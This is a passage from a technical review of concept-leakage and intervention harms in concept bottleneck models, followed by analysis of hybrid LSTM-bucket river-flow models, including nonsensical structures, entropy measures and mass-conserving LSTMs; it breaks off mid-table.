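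He has no equally direct way to train for localisation, because nobody can reliably compute the quantities in its formula for large representations. He hypothesises that localisation tends to follow anyway, because networks favour simple solutions. If training keeps supplying a concept's true value in one place, it is simpler for the label predictor to use that value than for the encoder to store a copy somewhere else.

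In one experiment that supports this, Espinosa Zarlenga chose 22 units in an ordinary network and overwrote them with true concept values while computing the extra loss. He never penalised the network for predicting the concepts badly. After training, an image with a given concept still got a higher value on the matching unit than an image without it about 81% of the time (chance is 50%).

The extra loss also made leaky models respond to corrections. With 22 bird concepts, corrections had barely improved several of these models, or had made them worse, but they improved them after training with the extra loss. With all 112 concepts, corrections improved the leaky models even without the extra loss, though some gained less than the clean model. The loss worked less well for models in which a correction overwrites the leaked information. On animal photographs with only 9 of 85 concepts, such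 models began with higher accuracy than the clean model, then lost some of it as the corrections started.

### Whether a side channel leaves the model readable

To test the charge about interpretability, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the 73.3% model with the clean one. The two predicted concepts almost equally well. He also listed the five bottleneck values with the largest weights for each species. The two models' lists shared 4.31 entries on average, close to the 4.45 shared by two clean models trained from different random starts. Without the extra loss, the overlap was only 2.01.

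These results suggest that the leaky model uses the named concepts much as the clean one does, but they don't show how much it uses everything else. Five hundred small weights can have more effect together than five large ones, and the effect of each weight also depends on the size of the number it multiplies. After several corrections, the leaky model was more accurate than the clean model was with all 22 concepts corrected, so information that a user could not see must have determined some of the leaky model's answers.

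Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such explanations are partial, but says a clean model with an incomplete concept set can't fully explain its predictions either. This confuses explaining what species a bird is with explaining why the model gave its answer. A clean model with 22 concepts will often name the wrong species, but a user can trace any answer it gives to those 22 values, which helps them predict what the model will do.

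He considers the safety concern legitimate and does not try to rebut it, but he regards reliance on accidental patterns as a general problem of neural networks.

### A correction that makes the error larger

Four months later, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, proved that sufficiency and localisation do not guarantee that a correction helps. Espinosa Zarlenga is one of the co-authors, so the paper is partly a revision of his own position. It defines the intervention harm of correcting a set of concepts S as

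harm(S) = loss(S) − loss(∅),

where loss(S) is the average loss after someone corrects the concepts in S, and loss(∅) is the average loss before any correction. A positive value means that true information made the predictions worse on average.

According to their Theorem 1, this harm can be arbitrarily large even if localisation holds exactly and sufficiency fails by an arbitrarily small amount. The proof constructs a model with one named concept, c, and one hidden factor, u, which are independent fair coin flips. The target is y = c + bu, where b can be any number above 1. Suppose b = 3 and the encoder gets c wrong 10% of the time.

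The side channel carries a number z that is 0 if the predicted concept matches u and 1 if it differs. The label predictor recovers u from z and the concept value it receives, then adds the concept value to three times u. Before any correction, it always recovers u, even when the predicted concept is wrong, because the encoder used the same wrong value to compute z.

Now let c and u both be 1, so that the target is 4, and let the encoder wrongly predict that c is 0.

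| | Concept value | Side channel z | Recovered u | Output | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| After correction | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

The person corrected the concept, but z still refers to the old value, so the label predictor now gets u wrong. Since u counts three times as much as c, the average squared error over all inputs rises from 0.1 to 0.9. In general, it rises from p to b²p, where p is how often the encoder is wrong.

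Localisation holds exactly, because both sides of its formula equal one bit. The formula compares only amounts of information, so it holds even though the true concept's bit is about c and the predicted concept, combined with z, reveals u. Sufficiency holds only approximately. With 10% errors, the side channel lacks 0.47 of the one bit it should hold about u, a large gap. With 1% errors, the gap shrinks to 0.08 bits, and a larger b keeps the harm high.

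The result is less severe than "as large as one likes" suggests, because raising b also increases the target's variance. As a share of that variance, the harm always stays below 4p, so it becomes small when the sufficiency gap does. The output is wrong 10% of the time both before and after the correction, but the correction makes the wrong answers worse.

Since the model has only one concept, correcting it means correcting everything, and L_int would penalise this behaviour. An encoder trained with that loss could send u through the side channel. The theorem shows that the two conditions are too weak, which Espinosa Zarlenga had partly conceded when he wrote that no property of the representation alone can guarantee useful corrections. It does not show that his training loss fails. The case against the loss comes from what happens when people correct only some concepts.

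### When wrong concepts cancel out

L_int measures a model only after someone has corrected every concept. A person with fifty concepts to correct will usually stop much earlier, and the model's answer can get worse after some corrections even if it is right once all of them are made.

This can happen without any leakage. Suppose a model looks for bone spurs on the left and right sides of a joint to predict how many sides have one. Each side's concept is 1 for a spur and 0 for none, and the label predictor adds the two. The x-ray shows a spur only on the right, so the true concepts are (0, 1), but the model confuses the sides and predicts (1, 0).

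| What the radiologist corrects | Concept values | Predicted number | True number |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| the left side only | (0, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| the right side only | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| both sides | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |

The concept set is complete, every value is zero or one, the label predictor is perfect, and L_int is zero. But if a radiologist checks the left side and correctly marks the spur as absent, the model's answer changes from right to wrong, because the two errors had cancelled out.

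On average, correcting one side still helps if the model makes mistakes on the two sides independently, but hurts if the model tends to swap the sides, because the count is then right until someone intervenes. Verghese and colleagues describe a related problem that can also occur with complete concept sets. When someone corrects one concept but not a related one, the label predictor may receive a combination that never occurred in training.

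### Training for partial corrections

To reduce such harm, Verghese and colleagues add a monotonic loss, which penalises any single correction that makes the prediction worse:

L_mono = the average of max(0, ℓ(S ∪ {i}) − ℓ(S)).

Here ℓ(S) is the loss on one example after someone corrects the concepts in S, and i is the next concept to correct. If the extra correction helps or changes nothing, the penalty is zero. The number of possible sets doubles with each added concept, so training uses a few randomly sampled sets and next concepts. The penalty can change the side channel and the label predictor but not the concept predictions, because training might otherwise lower the penalty by making those predictions less accurate.

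The researchers first tested this on synthetic data with five named concepts and between two and fifteen hidden ones, checking every possible order of correction. Without either L_int or L_mono, 84% of the orders made the average prediction worse at some stage than it was before any correction. L_int removed the harm at the end of the sequence but not at earlier stages. Adding L_mono cut the largest harm at those earlier stages by up to 99.7%. L_mono alone did less to improve the result after all five corrections, so the two losses work best together.

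For the birds, they drew up 80 lists of 50 concepts, trained three models on each list, and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. Without either extra loss, correcting all 50 concepts raised the average loss by 0.0198. With L_int, it lowered the loss by 0.0019, but 91.2% of the orders still went through a harmful stage. L_mono reduced that share to 51.4% and cut the average size of the worst harm by 92.6%, from 0.0054 to 0.0004. Species accuracy stayed close to 78% in all three cases, but concept predictions were somewhat less accurate with the extra losses.

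The 91.2% is less alarming than it looks, because the researchers counted an order as harmful if the average loss rose by more than 0.00000001. A rise of 0.0054 is roughly equivalent to the model's probability for the right species falling from 0.500 to 0.497. Both kinds of harm were larger for concept lists that left more species information unexplained, which is a concern for specialised tasks where experts can name only part of what matters.

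This kind of training cannot remove all harm. In the bone-spur example, any label predictor that is right for every true pair of concepts must output 1 for (1, 0) and 0 for (0, 0). If the predictor has no side channel, correcting only the left side therefore makes a correct answer wrong. Only better concept predictions, or a person who checks both sides, can prevent this.

Average accuracy over thousands of images can also hide what happens to individual ones. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), a mild adjustment of the concept scores raised accuracy on the birds from 76.5% to 83.2%. It corrected 60.7% of the wrong answers (about 830 birds) but made 9.9% of the right answers wrong (about 440 birds).

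### Corrections on unfamiliar images

Corrections would be especially useful on a noisy x-ray that a radiologist can still read but the model can't. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) found that leaky models can fail in this situation. They added speckled noise to test images and corrected the concepts one group at a time. Concept embedding models made good use of corrections on clean images, despite incomplete concept sets. On noisy images, they remained much less accurate even after the researchers corrected every concept.

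The cause is how these models carry out a correction. An ordinary concept bottleneck model replaces a corrected concept's score with a fixed number, such as 1 for "present". Once someone has corrected all the concepts, its label predictor receives the same numbers for a noisy image as for a clean one. A concept embedding model instead computes two lists of numbers from the image, one for "present" and one for "absent", and a correction switches between them, so the noise still reaches the label predictor. The researchers call this leakage poisoning, and a side channel has the same weakness.

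Bounded intervenability is a proposed minimum standard. It requires that, after a person corrects some concepts, the model be at least as accurate as the best predictor that sees only those corrected values. A model that falls below this standard is less accurate than it would be if it ignored the image and used only the corrections.

Their remedy, MixCEM, gives each concept two fixed lists of numbers, one for "present" and one for "absent", and adds information from the image to them. It multiplies the added part by 1 − H(p), where p is the predicted probability of the concept and H(p) is its uncertainty in bits. The added part therefore disappears when p is 0.5 and keeps about 92% of its size when p is 0.99. Training also requires the fixed lists alone to predict the target well when all the concepts are correct.

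On noisy animal photographs with a tenth of the usual concepts, MixCEM was up to about 48 percentage points more accurate after corrections than a concept embedding model. It usually met the minimum standard, but not on the CIFAR-10 images, whose concept labels came from an automatic annotator. Without corrections, noise in 5% of the pixels still reduced its accuracy on the birds from about 75% to 30%. The design relies on the model becoming less confident when an image is unfamiliar. If it doesn't, most of the misleading information gets through. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also note that experts can't correct a concept when the noise is so bad that they can't recognise it either.

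### What a person can rely on after checking a few concepts

People correct only a few concepts. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) asked 12 dermatology experts to diagnose skin images with a model that used 22 concepts. Only seven of the experts changed any concept values. On the images where they did, they changed 2.5 concepts on average, and only 14 of their 93 changes altered the model's diagnosis. The changes did not significantly improve the accuracy of the final diagnoses.

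*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports larger studies that suggest when corrections help. The models used six yes-or-no concepts and had separately trained parts, so there should have been almost no leakage. In one study, participants distinguished two species of sparrow. Those who could edit the concept values changed 33% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones. They identified the species correctly 83% of the time, compared with 79% for people who saw only the model's answer and 73% for people without help. The difference between 83% and 79% was not statistically significant.

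Participants were right on 88% of the birds for which they changed a concept and 79% of the others. They chose when to intervene, so the corrections may not explain the whole difference. In the other study, people looked for fraudulent emails using vaguer concepts such as "operational tone", and changing those concepts did not help. In both studies, about a third of the people who could edit concepts never did. Removing leakage will not help much if people leave most wrong concepts uncorrected.

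A person with time for only a few checks should therefore treat a changed answer as a reason to look again, not as an improvement. It makes sense to check related concepts together, such as both sides of a joint or all the wing colours, because a partly corrected group can be more misleading than an uncorrected one. With an unfamiliar image, a few corrections give little protection even in a model without leakage, because the model still computes the remaining scores from that image.

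Developers can tell users more than they usually do about how corrections affect a model. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measures the benefit of interventions under a budget, which limits how many concepts a person may correct. If radiologists will check three concepts, the useful test is to make three corrections in the order radiologists would make them, then report how the answers changed, including how many got worse. Verghese and colleagues trained and tested with random orders, so their results may not carry over to the concepts that people choose.

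Developers can also enter wrong concept values on purpose. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) reports that correct values helped more, and incorrect values hurt more, in models whose evidence for each concept was better aligned and more concentrated. If accuracy hardly falls when someone enters false values for important concepts, the model is probably getting its answer some other way, and correcting those concepts won't give people much control over it.

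## River-flow models that perform well with a nonsensical structure

Researchers can test whether a classifier depends on its concepts by entering false values for them. Hydrologists have run a similar test on hybrid river models by falsifying the structure. They connected a model's water stores in an order that makes no physical sense and let a neural network adjust the parameters. In most rivers, this hybrid still predicted the flow more accurately than a conventional model with a sensible structure.

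### Bucket models, LSTMs and the score that compares them

Rainfall-runoff prediction uses the weather over a river's basin, the land that drains into it, to estimate how much water the river carries each day. Flood forecasters and water managers rely on these estimates. The main inputs are precipitation, temperature and potential evapotranspiration, which is the water that soil and plants would lose to the air if they never ran short of it. Hydrologists often divide the river's flow by the area of the basin to get a depth in millimetres per day, which they can compare directly with the rain.

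The traditional tool is a bucket model, which treats the basin as one or more stores of water. For a single store,

dS/dt = P − ET − Q,

where S is the water in the store, P is precipitation, ET is the water lost to the air, and Q is the flow into the river. The model also needs a rule for how fast the store drains. The simplest rule is Q = S/k, where the recession constant k is a number of days. A store that holds 100 mm and has a k of 50 releases 2 mm a day. Hydrologists calibrate k by finding the value that best reproduces past flows, and then leave it alone.

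Most working models have several stores. The Simple Hydrological Model (SHM), which is closely related to the widely used HBV model, has five: snow, the soil above the water table, and three stores that feed the river quickly (fast flow), less quickly (interflow) and slowly (baseflow). Eight parameters control how water moves between them. A hydrologist can read the soil store as an estimate of soil moisture, or explain a flood by noting that the soil was already full.

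A long short-term memory network (LSTM) predicts the same flow without any named stores. It reads the weather day by day and updates a memory:

(cₜ, hₜ) = f(xₜ, cₜ₋₁, hₜ₋₁).

Here xₜ is the day's weather and fixed facts about the basin, cₜ is the memory, and hₜ is the hidden state, a list of numbers from which a final layer computes the flow. Learned gates control how much of the old memory to keep, how much new information to add and how much to pass on. Lees, Reece and colleagues (2022) point out in *Hydrological concept formation inside long short-term memory (LSTM) networks* that bucket models have the same general form, since today's stores depend on today's weather and yesterday's stores. But in an LSTM, training determines what the memory holds, and nothing requires the water that enters to equal the water that leaves plus the water that stays.

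Hydrologists score both kinds of model with the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency,

NSE = 1 − Σ(Q_obs − Q_sim)² / Σ(Q_obs − Q_mean)²,

where Q_obs is the observed flow on a given day, Q_sim is the model's prediction, Q_mean is the average observed flow, and the sums run over all the days in the test. A perfect model scores 1. A model that predicts the average flow every day scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. Squaring gives large errors, which mostly occur during floods, much more weight than small ones.

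### Letting a network reset the parameters every day

LSTMs have generally beaten bucket models on this measure. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Differentiable, learnable, regionalized process-based models with multiphysical outputs*, tried to match LSTM performance while keeping the bucket model's water stores. In their hybrid model, an LSTM takes in the weather and a description of the basin and outputs the parameters of HBV, a bucket model, which then computes the flow. Training compares that flow with the river's records and adjusts the network through the HBV equations. It uses no target values for the parameters, because most of them have no measurements.

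Most parameters stayed constant, as in an ordinary bucket model, but the network could give two of them a new value every day. One controls how much rain runs off soil of a given wetness, and the other how strongly dry soil limits evaporation. Across 671 US basins, the median NSE was 0.628 for the original HBV with constant parameters chosen by a network, 0.694 for a modified HBV with constant parameters, and 0.715 for the version with two daily parameters. An LSTM alone reached 0.72.

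Feng and colleagues gave physical reasons for the daily values. The runoff parameter mostly followed the yearly rise and fall of water stored in the basin. They suggested that it made up for HBV's failure to let deep groundwater affect how much rain runs off the surface. But they warned against making many parameters daily. Because an LSTM is so powerful, they wrote, such a model would probably be accurate whatever its equations were, and "the system may revert to being an LSTM variant". Some parameters, such as the rate at which groundwater drains, should not change from day to day.

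### One bucket, and several in the wrong order

Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues (2024), in *To bucket or not to bucket?*, put this warning to the test by making every parameter daily. Their LSTM set all eight parameters of SHM each day. To keep the values plausible, they converted each raw network output o into a parameter θ with

θ = θ_min + σ(o) (θ_max − θ_min),

where σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and θ_min and θ_max are limits based on earlier hydrological studies. Without these limits, training never found a working model. They trained on flow records from 1980 to 1997 and tested on records from 1998 to 2008, for 669 basins in Great Britain.

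They then replaced SHM with two worse structures. The first was a single bucket, with one parameter for how slowly it drains and another that scales evaporation. It has no snow, no separate soil and no distinction between fast and slow flow. The second, which they named NonSense, sends all the water through the baseflow store, then the interflow store, then the soil, and finally into the river. In a real basin, rain reaches the soil first. The parameter limits also forced the baseflow store to drain faster than the interflow store, the opposite of what their names mean.

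| Structure | Median NSE with constant parameters | Median NSE with daily parameters from an LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| SHM | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Single bucket | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| NonSense | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| None (LSTM alone) | – | 0.87 |

With constant parameters, the structures rank in the order a hydrologist would expect. With daily parameters, the single bucket does slightly better than SHM, and NonSense is only 0.04 behind. The NonSense hybrid was also more accurate than the conventional SHM in 60% of the basins, even though Acuña Espinoza and colleagues had calibrated SHM separately for each basin. It might have done even better with wider limits on drainage times, because training pushed those of its first two stores to the lowest values allowed.

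Human interference with rivers does not explain these results. Dams and water transfers put conventional bucket models at a disadvantage, so Acuña Espinoza and colleagues repeated the comparison on 60 basins with nearly natural flow. The LSTM scored 0.88, the SHM hybrid 0.87, the bucket hybrid 0.88 and the NonSense hybrid 0.82, while SHM alone stayed at 0.76. The researchers advise against using the accuracy of such hybrids to decide which theory of a basin is right.

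All three structures conserve water, so the network could not make any of them send more water down the river than had fallen as rain or snow. The LSTM alone had an NSE below zero in only 3 basins, compared with 44 for the SHM hybrid. Of those 44 basins, 37 were also the worst for SHM alone, which suggests faulty weather data. If a basin's rainfall figures are too low, an LSTM can learn to predict more flow than they allow, but a model that conserves water cannot.

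### How a parameter comes to carry the forecast

The recession constant k is supposed to describe how slowly a basin drains, which depends mainly on soil, rock and slope, and these hardly change from one day to the next. Suppose the single bucket holds 100 mm on both Monday and Tuesday, but the river carries 2 mm on Monday and 10 mm on Tuesday. A network can get both days right by setting k to 50 and then to 10. In general, it only has to set k = S/Q, where S is the water in the bucket and Q is the network's own estimate of the flow. It can estimate Q because it receives the same weather data as the bucket, plus more facts about the basin. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues allowed k to range from 1 to 500 days, so a store of 100 mm could produce any flow from 0.2 to 100 mm a day.

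A k chosen this way is a forecast of the river's flow expressed as a number of days. This is leakage, as in the image classifiers, but it is easier to spot than information encoded in the decimals of a concept score, because anyone who plots k over time can see it change.

An anonymous reviewer went further and proposed a model with no store, Q = c × P, in which the network sets the runoff share c each day. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues replied that it would very likely match the LSTM but would explain nothing and provide no soil moisture to inspect. Both overlooked that on dry days, when P is zero, the formula gives zero flow whatever c is, although most rivers keep flowing between storms. A structure must at least hold some water back for later, which even the single bucket does.

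Acuña Espinoza and colleagues argue that the network would keep the parameters constant in a perfect bucket model, so any variation is a sign that it is compensating for something. They plotted several parameters for two basins. In the first, the two soil parameters rose in dry seasons and fell in wet ones, which let more water reach the river in winter. In the second, most parameters jumped from day to day. Daily parameters had raised the second basin's NSE from 0.73 to 0.90, a gain four times as large as in the first.

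The seasonal pattern looks more physically plausible than the jumps and may reflect a real process, since water moves more slowly through dry soil. However, a network that used the parameter only to raise flow in winter and lower it in summer would produce the same pattern, so a plausible curve is weak evidence that the parameter still represents the quantity it is named after.

### A soil-moisture check that nonsense also passes

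Supporters of hybrid models argue that these models can be useful even if they predict no better than an LSTM. Hybrids also output variables they were not trained on, such as soil moisture, which a hydrologist can compare with other evidence.

Acuña Espinoza and colleagues made this comparison using ERA5-Land, a global reconstruction of past land conditions. The SHM hybrid had learned from river flow alone, and its soil store had a median correlation of 0.86 with ERA5-Land's soil moisture. The correlation was 0.82 for the single bucket, 0.85 for NonSense, and 0.86 for ordinary SHM with constant parameters. The comparison therefore could not distinguish a sensible structure from an absurd one, and it did not show that the network had improved the soil store.

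Acuña Espinoza and colleagues attribute the high scores to the strong influence of rain and evaporation on soil moisture. Every version of the model receives the same rain and evaporation data, so almost any store will fill in a wet winter and empty in a dry summer. Lees and colleagues explain that ERA5-Land also calculates soil moisture from weather, using reconstructed weather data and no soil observations. They consider it independent of the British river dataset. The two come from separate sources but describe the same weather over the same places, so two models may agree about soil moisture mainly because both respond to that weather.

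Correlation also ignores much of what a user might care about. For example, a store that is always twice as full as it should be gets the same score as a correct one. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues accepted this because they wanted to compare timing, not amounts. A reviewer objected that correlation is a very weak test for anything with a yearly cycle. The researchers also compared each model with four soil depths and reported the one that gave the highest correlations, 28 to 100 cm. These limitations don't make the 0.86 wrong, but it should be compared with the 0.85 that the nonsensical structure achieved.

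An opaque network can pass the same check with the help of a probe, a small model that tests what information another model holds. Lees and colleagues trained an LSTM on river flow, recorded its memory each day, and fitted a linear regression as a probe to predict ERA5-Land's soil moisture from that memory. They used a single set of weights for all the basins. In control experiments, they paired the memory with soil moisture from the wrong basin or the wrong time, and concluded that the information was specific to each place and date. The probe's median correlation was 0.90, higher than that of any of the hybrids.

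The comparison favours the probe, because it was trained on ERA5-Land and the hybrids were not. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues concede, though, that a linear probe needs few data points, which reduces the hybrid's advantage. As a tool for oversight, a probe is limited because it shows that someone could work out soil moisture from the LSTM's memory, but not that the LSTM uses soil moisture to predict river flow.

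Some of the evidence is more favourable to hybrids. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues compared the soil store in the SHM hybrid with the one in ordinary SHM and found a median correlation of 0.96. The network could have made the soil store behave strangely, but over most of Britain it didn't. They conclude that daily parameters compromise the model's physical meaning only "partially", and that a well-designed structure keeps some of it. But the result covers only one of the five stores, and shared weather must account for part of this agreement too.

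A physical structure may also help in conditions that are rare in the training data. In *Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model*, Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues (2025) found that hybrids and LSTMs performed about equally well in most cases, but hybrids made slightly smaller errors in the most extreme floods and could predict higher peaks.

### Measuring how hard the network works

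If neither river flow nor soil moisture can show whether a hybrid follows its structure, researchers have to examine what the network does. In *When physics gets in the way*, Álvarez Chaves, Acuña Espinoza and colleagues (2026) measure how much the network's values vary over time. The values should vary little if the bucket model is correct, and constantly if the network has to correct a bad one.

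Their measure is differential entropy,

H(X) = −∫ p(x) log p(x) dx,

where p(x) describes how often the quantity X takes values near x. The more widely the values scatter, the higher the entropy. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A quantity spread evenly over a range of width 1 has an entropy of 0, one confined to a tenth of that range has −2.3 nats, and one that barely moves has a very large negative value.

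Álvarez Chaves and colleagues first measured the entropy of the daily parameters, but the results were misleading when models had different numbers of parameters. Adding a useless parameter that the network holds almost constant lowers the total entropy, so a needlessly complicated model could look better. They therefore measured the entropy of the LSTM's hidden state, which they could give the same number of values in every model. This also let them use an LSTM without any buckets as a baseline. Lower entropy than the baseline means that a hybrid's structure is making the network's task easier, while higher entropy means that the network is counteracting the structure.

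They tested the method on artificial rivers for which they knew the truth. Using real British weather, they computed the flow Q from the water S in a single store with the rule Q = S^β/k, where β = 1.2 and k = 24, and a third parameter scaled evaporation by 0.8. They then trained hybrids with various structures on that flow, and all of them fitted it almost perfectly.

When the structure was correct, the network kept all three parameters nearly constant at their true values. When the structure had the simpler rule Q = S/k, the network varied k, raising it when the flow was low and lowering it when the flow was high. This made up for the missing exponent, because S/k equals S^1.2/24 only if k is 24/S^0.2. That is 12 days with 32 mm in the store and 8 days with 243 mm.

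Another hybrid had the correct rule plus an unnecessary threshold, below which the store released no water. The network kept the threshold at zero, which turned the model back into the true one. Entropy ranked the models sensibly. From lowest to highest, they were the true structure, the one with the extra threshold, the LSTM alone, the single store with the wrong rule, and a model with two such stores.

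### Switched-off stores in British rivers

The ranking was much stranger on real rivers, when Álvarez Chaves and colleagues retrained the SHM, single-bucket and NonSense hybrids on 671 British basins and compared them with an LSTM alone.

| Model | Median entropy of the hidden state (nats) |
|---|---|
| LSTM alone | −151.2 |
| NonSense hybrid | −128.2 |
| SHM hybrid | −113.1 |
| Single-bucket hybrid | −111.0 |

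The LSTM alone had the lowest entropy in 91% of the 671 basins, while the SHM hybrid had the lowest in 8 basins. By this measure, the physical structures usually made prediction harder, and the nonsensical structure hindered it less than the realistic one.

To find out how, Álvarez Chaves and colleagues examined one basin where the NonSense hybrid had the lowest entropy of all four models. The network had taken two of the three stores largely out of action. It adjusted the drainage of the baseflow store so that the water level there stayed almost flat, and a store whose level never changes simply passes on whatever comes in. It dealt with the soil store by a different route. The flow out of that store follows the rule

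outflow = inflow × (S/S_max)^β,

where S is the water in the soil and S_max is the most it can hold. The network kept S_max close to S every day. The ratio was then close to 1, and nearly all the water went straight through. What remained behaved much like a single bucket with a short delay, which is a reasonable model of a river. But someone who took S_max at its word would conclude that the soil's capacity rises and falls with its wetness.

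The network also changed how the realistic model routed water. In the same basin, the SHM hybrid left its baseflow store unused and sent most of the water through the fast-flow store. Ordinary SHM was already accurate there, and the hybrid improved on it only slightly, so a hydrologist who compared the two predicted flows would not have noticed the change. Anyone who used the hybrid to estimate how much of the river's flow came from slow groundwater would have relied on a store that the model did not use. Guthke, Álvarez Chaves and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Physics-constrained or physics-ignored?* that it is "risky at best" to call a hybrid interpretable on the basis of the structure its designers prescribed.

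Low entropy can therefore mean either that the network keeps to the structure or that it has rebuilt it in an easy way. Álvarez Chaves and colleagues say that only plots of the parameters and stores can show which has happened. They also showed why entropy alone is not enough by running each bucket model with constant parameters and giving its results to an LSTM as extra inputs. The NonSense model's results lowered the LSTM's entropy in almost 80% of the basins, while those of the other two made little difference overall.

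### What the referees disputed

In the published reviews, Georgios Blougouras and Shijie Jiang doubted that low entropy reflects a faithful model. They argued that, because of equifinality, the network may have found a convenient combination of parameters in which errors cancel out. They also asked whether the results depend on the size of the network. In *Reply to RC1* (2025), Álvarez Chaves and colleagues answered that the absolute values do, but that four of the artificial cases kept the same order with five hidden values instead of ten.

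An anonymous referee objected that "entropy measures variability, not correctness". Even if the structure is right, a network may need to vary a lot because the data are noisy or the basin is changeable. In *Reply to RC2* (2025), Álvarez Chaves and colleagues said they compare each hybrid with an LSTM in the same basin for this reason, since the noise is the same for both. That answers only part of the objection, because an LSTM can correct for bad rainfall data directly, while a hybrid can do so only by working around its own water balance. Bad data can therefore make a good structure look harmful.

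The same referee asked how anyone could say that hybrids ignore physics when their soil moisture agrees with independent estimates. Álvarez Chaves and colleagues replied that the NonSense hybrid had scored 0.85 on this test, and that the test is easy because soil moisture mostly follows the rain. Their argument is stronger than the referee's. The referee still made a good suggestion, which was to train the models on several internal variables as well as flow and see whether the nonsensical structure could perform as well as the others. Álvarez Chaves and colleagues left that for future work.

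The referee also thought it was a mistake to let every parameter vary daily, and suggested trying just one. In the second round of review, Álvarez Chaves and colleagues did this with SHM, letting the network change only the exponent β in the soil store. This version was slightly more accurate than ordinary SHM but less accurate than the full hybrid. Entropy was higher than when all eight parameters could vary, which they attribute to the network compensating for problems throughout the model with only one parameter.

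This is plausible, but it counts against entropy as a measure of lost meaning. With seven parameters constant, the network has far fewer ways to switch off a store, so the model should keep more of its intended structure, yet its score is worse. Entropy seems to measure how much the network does, whether or not that overrides the physics.

The measure also has a mathematical weakness, because differential entropy depends on scale. In the British study, the hidden state had 64 values, all limited to the range from −1 to 1, but a network need not use the whole range. If all 64 varied half as widely, the entropy would fall by 64 × ln 2, or about 44 nats, which is more than the 38-nat gap between the LSTM and the SHM hybrid. The values would still carry the same information, and the final layer could compensate by doubling its weights. The networks also produce different outputs, since an LSTM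 alone outputs one number a day and the SHM hybrid's network outputs eight. The 91% figure is therefore much less convincing evidence than the plots of idle stores, which do not depend on entropy.

The referee declined to support publication of *When physics gets in the way* (2026), but the editor accepted it in December 2025 after two rounds of major revision. In their second *Author's response* (2025), Álvarez Chaves and colleagues wrote that low entropy indicates an adequate physical representation, but in the published article they warn that it does not guarantee that the network has followed the structure. Only the published version fits their NonSense results.

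Álvarez Chaves and colleagues' response to the referee also includes two basins where the physics seems to hold up. Ordinary SHM had an NSE of 0.900 in one and 0.926 in the other, compared with 0.923 and 0.957 for the hybrid. Both hybrids had lower entropy than the LSTM alone. They take this as a sign that SHM suits these basins. A modeller could also choose between SHM and the hybrid here without calculating entropy. If constant parameters lower NSE by only two or three hundredths, a hydrologist who has to explain the forecast may prefer them, because the network then has no daily parameters through which to pass its own forecast.

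## Water-balance laws and supervised snow and soil stores in river models

The expert knowledge in a bucket model consists of a water balance, which is certainly true, and an arrangement of stores, which is a simplified guess about the basin and may be wrong. Even the nonsensical structure obeyed the water balance, so this law alone doesn't make a model's parts meaningful. It might still make a network more accurate or easier to check.

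An ordinary LSTM isn't constrained to satisfy the water balance. In *Capabilities of Deep Learning Models on Learning Physical Relationships* (2021), an LSTM given no precipitation still predicted some river flow. The predicted flow even fell in winter and rose in the snowmelt season, because the network had learned to link flow directly to air temperature.

### A network that cannot create water

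Hoedt, Kratzert and colleagues (2021), in *MC-LSTM*, redesigned the LSTM so that each memory cell holds an amount of water. Only precipitation adds water to the cells of this mass-conserving LSTM. The other inputs, such as temperature, sunlight and facts about the basin, control where the water goes. Each day the model computes

m = R cₜ₋₁ + i xₜ,

cₜ = (1 − o) ⊙ m,

hₜ = o ⊙ m.

Here cₜ₋₁ lists the water in each cell on the previous day, and xₜ is the current day's precipitation. The network sets i, the shares of precipitation that go to each cell, which add up to one. The table R moves water between cells, and each of its columns also adds up to one, so no water is lost. m is the water in each cell before any flows out. The fractions o then determine how much flows out (hₜ) and how much stays (cₜ), and ⊙ means multiplication cell by cell.

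Suppose two cells hold 20 and 80 mm of water, and 10 mm of rain falls. The network sends 30% of the rain to the first cell and 70% to the second, moves no water between them, and releases a tenth of the water in each. The cells fill to 23 and 87 mm, release 2.3 and 8.7 mm, and keep 20.7 and 78.3 mm. The water released and the water kept add up to 110 mm, which is the original 100 mm plus the rain. If the network released a larger fraction, less water would stay in the cells, but the total would be the same.

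A real basin also loses water to the air and to deep groundwater, and river records don't include these losses. Nearing and colleagues therefore leave one cell out when they add up the streamflow. If the first cell in the example is the one left out, the river receives 8.7 mm and the other 2.3 mm counts as an unobserved loss.

The sink weakens the water-balance law considerably because no measurement limits how much water enters it. Over many years, the modelled river can carry any amount of water up to the total precipitation plus what the basin held at the start.

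Hoedt and colleagues tested the design on 447 US basins. Its median NSE was 0.744, compared with 0.763 for an ordinary LSTM and 0.676 for the best of the conventional models. It underestimated the highest 2% of flows by a median of 14.7%, slightly less than the LSTM's 15.7%.

They also checked whether the network's memory cells tracked snow. In one basin, the combined water in four cells had a correlation of at least 0.8 with the snowpack computed by Snow-17, an established snow model, although the network had never received snow data. The cells hold millimetres of water, so the comparison is more natural than it would be for an ordinary LSTM. But they labelled the cells "snow" only after training, and Snow-17 is itself a model driven by weather. A nonsensical river model had passed a similar check on soil moisture.

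### When the rain gauge is wrong

A true law can still cause errors when the data are wrong. Suppose 1,000 mm of rain falls on a basin in a year, half of it reaches the river, half evaporates, and storage has no net change. The rain gauge reads 10% low, so it records 900 mm.

| | Rain | River flow | Evaporation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 1,000 mm | 500 mm | 500 mm |
| Conserving model that matches the river | 900 mm | 500 mm | 400 mm |
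| Conserving model that matches evaporation | 900 mm | 400 mm | 500 mm |
| Unconstrained network | 900 mm | 500 mm | not computed |

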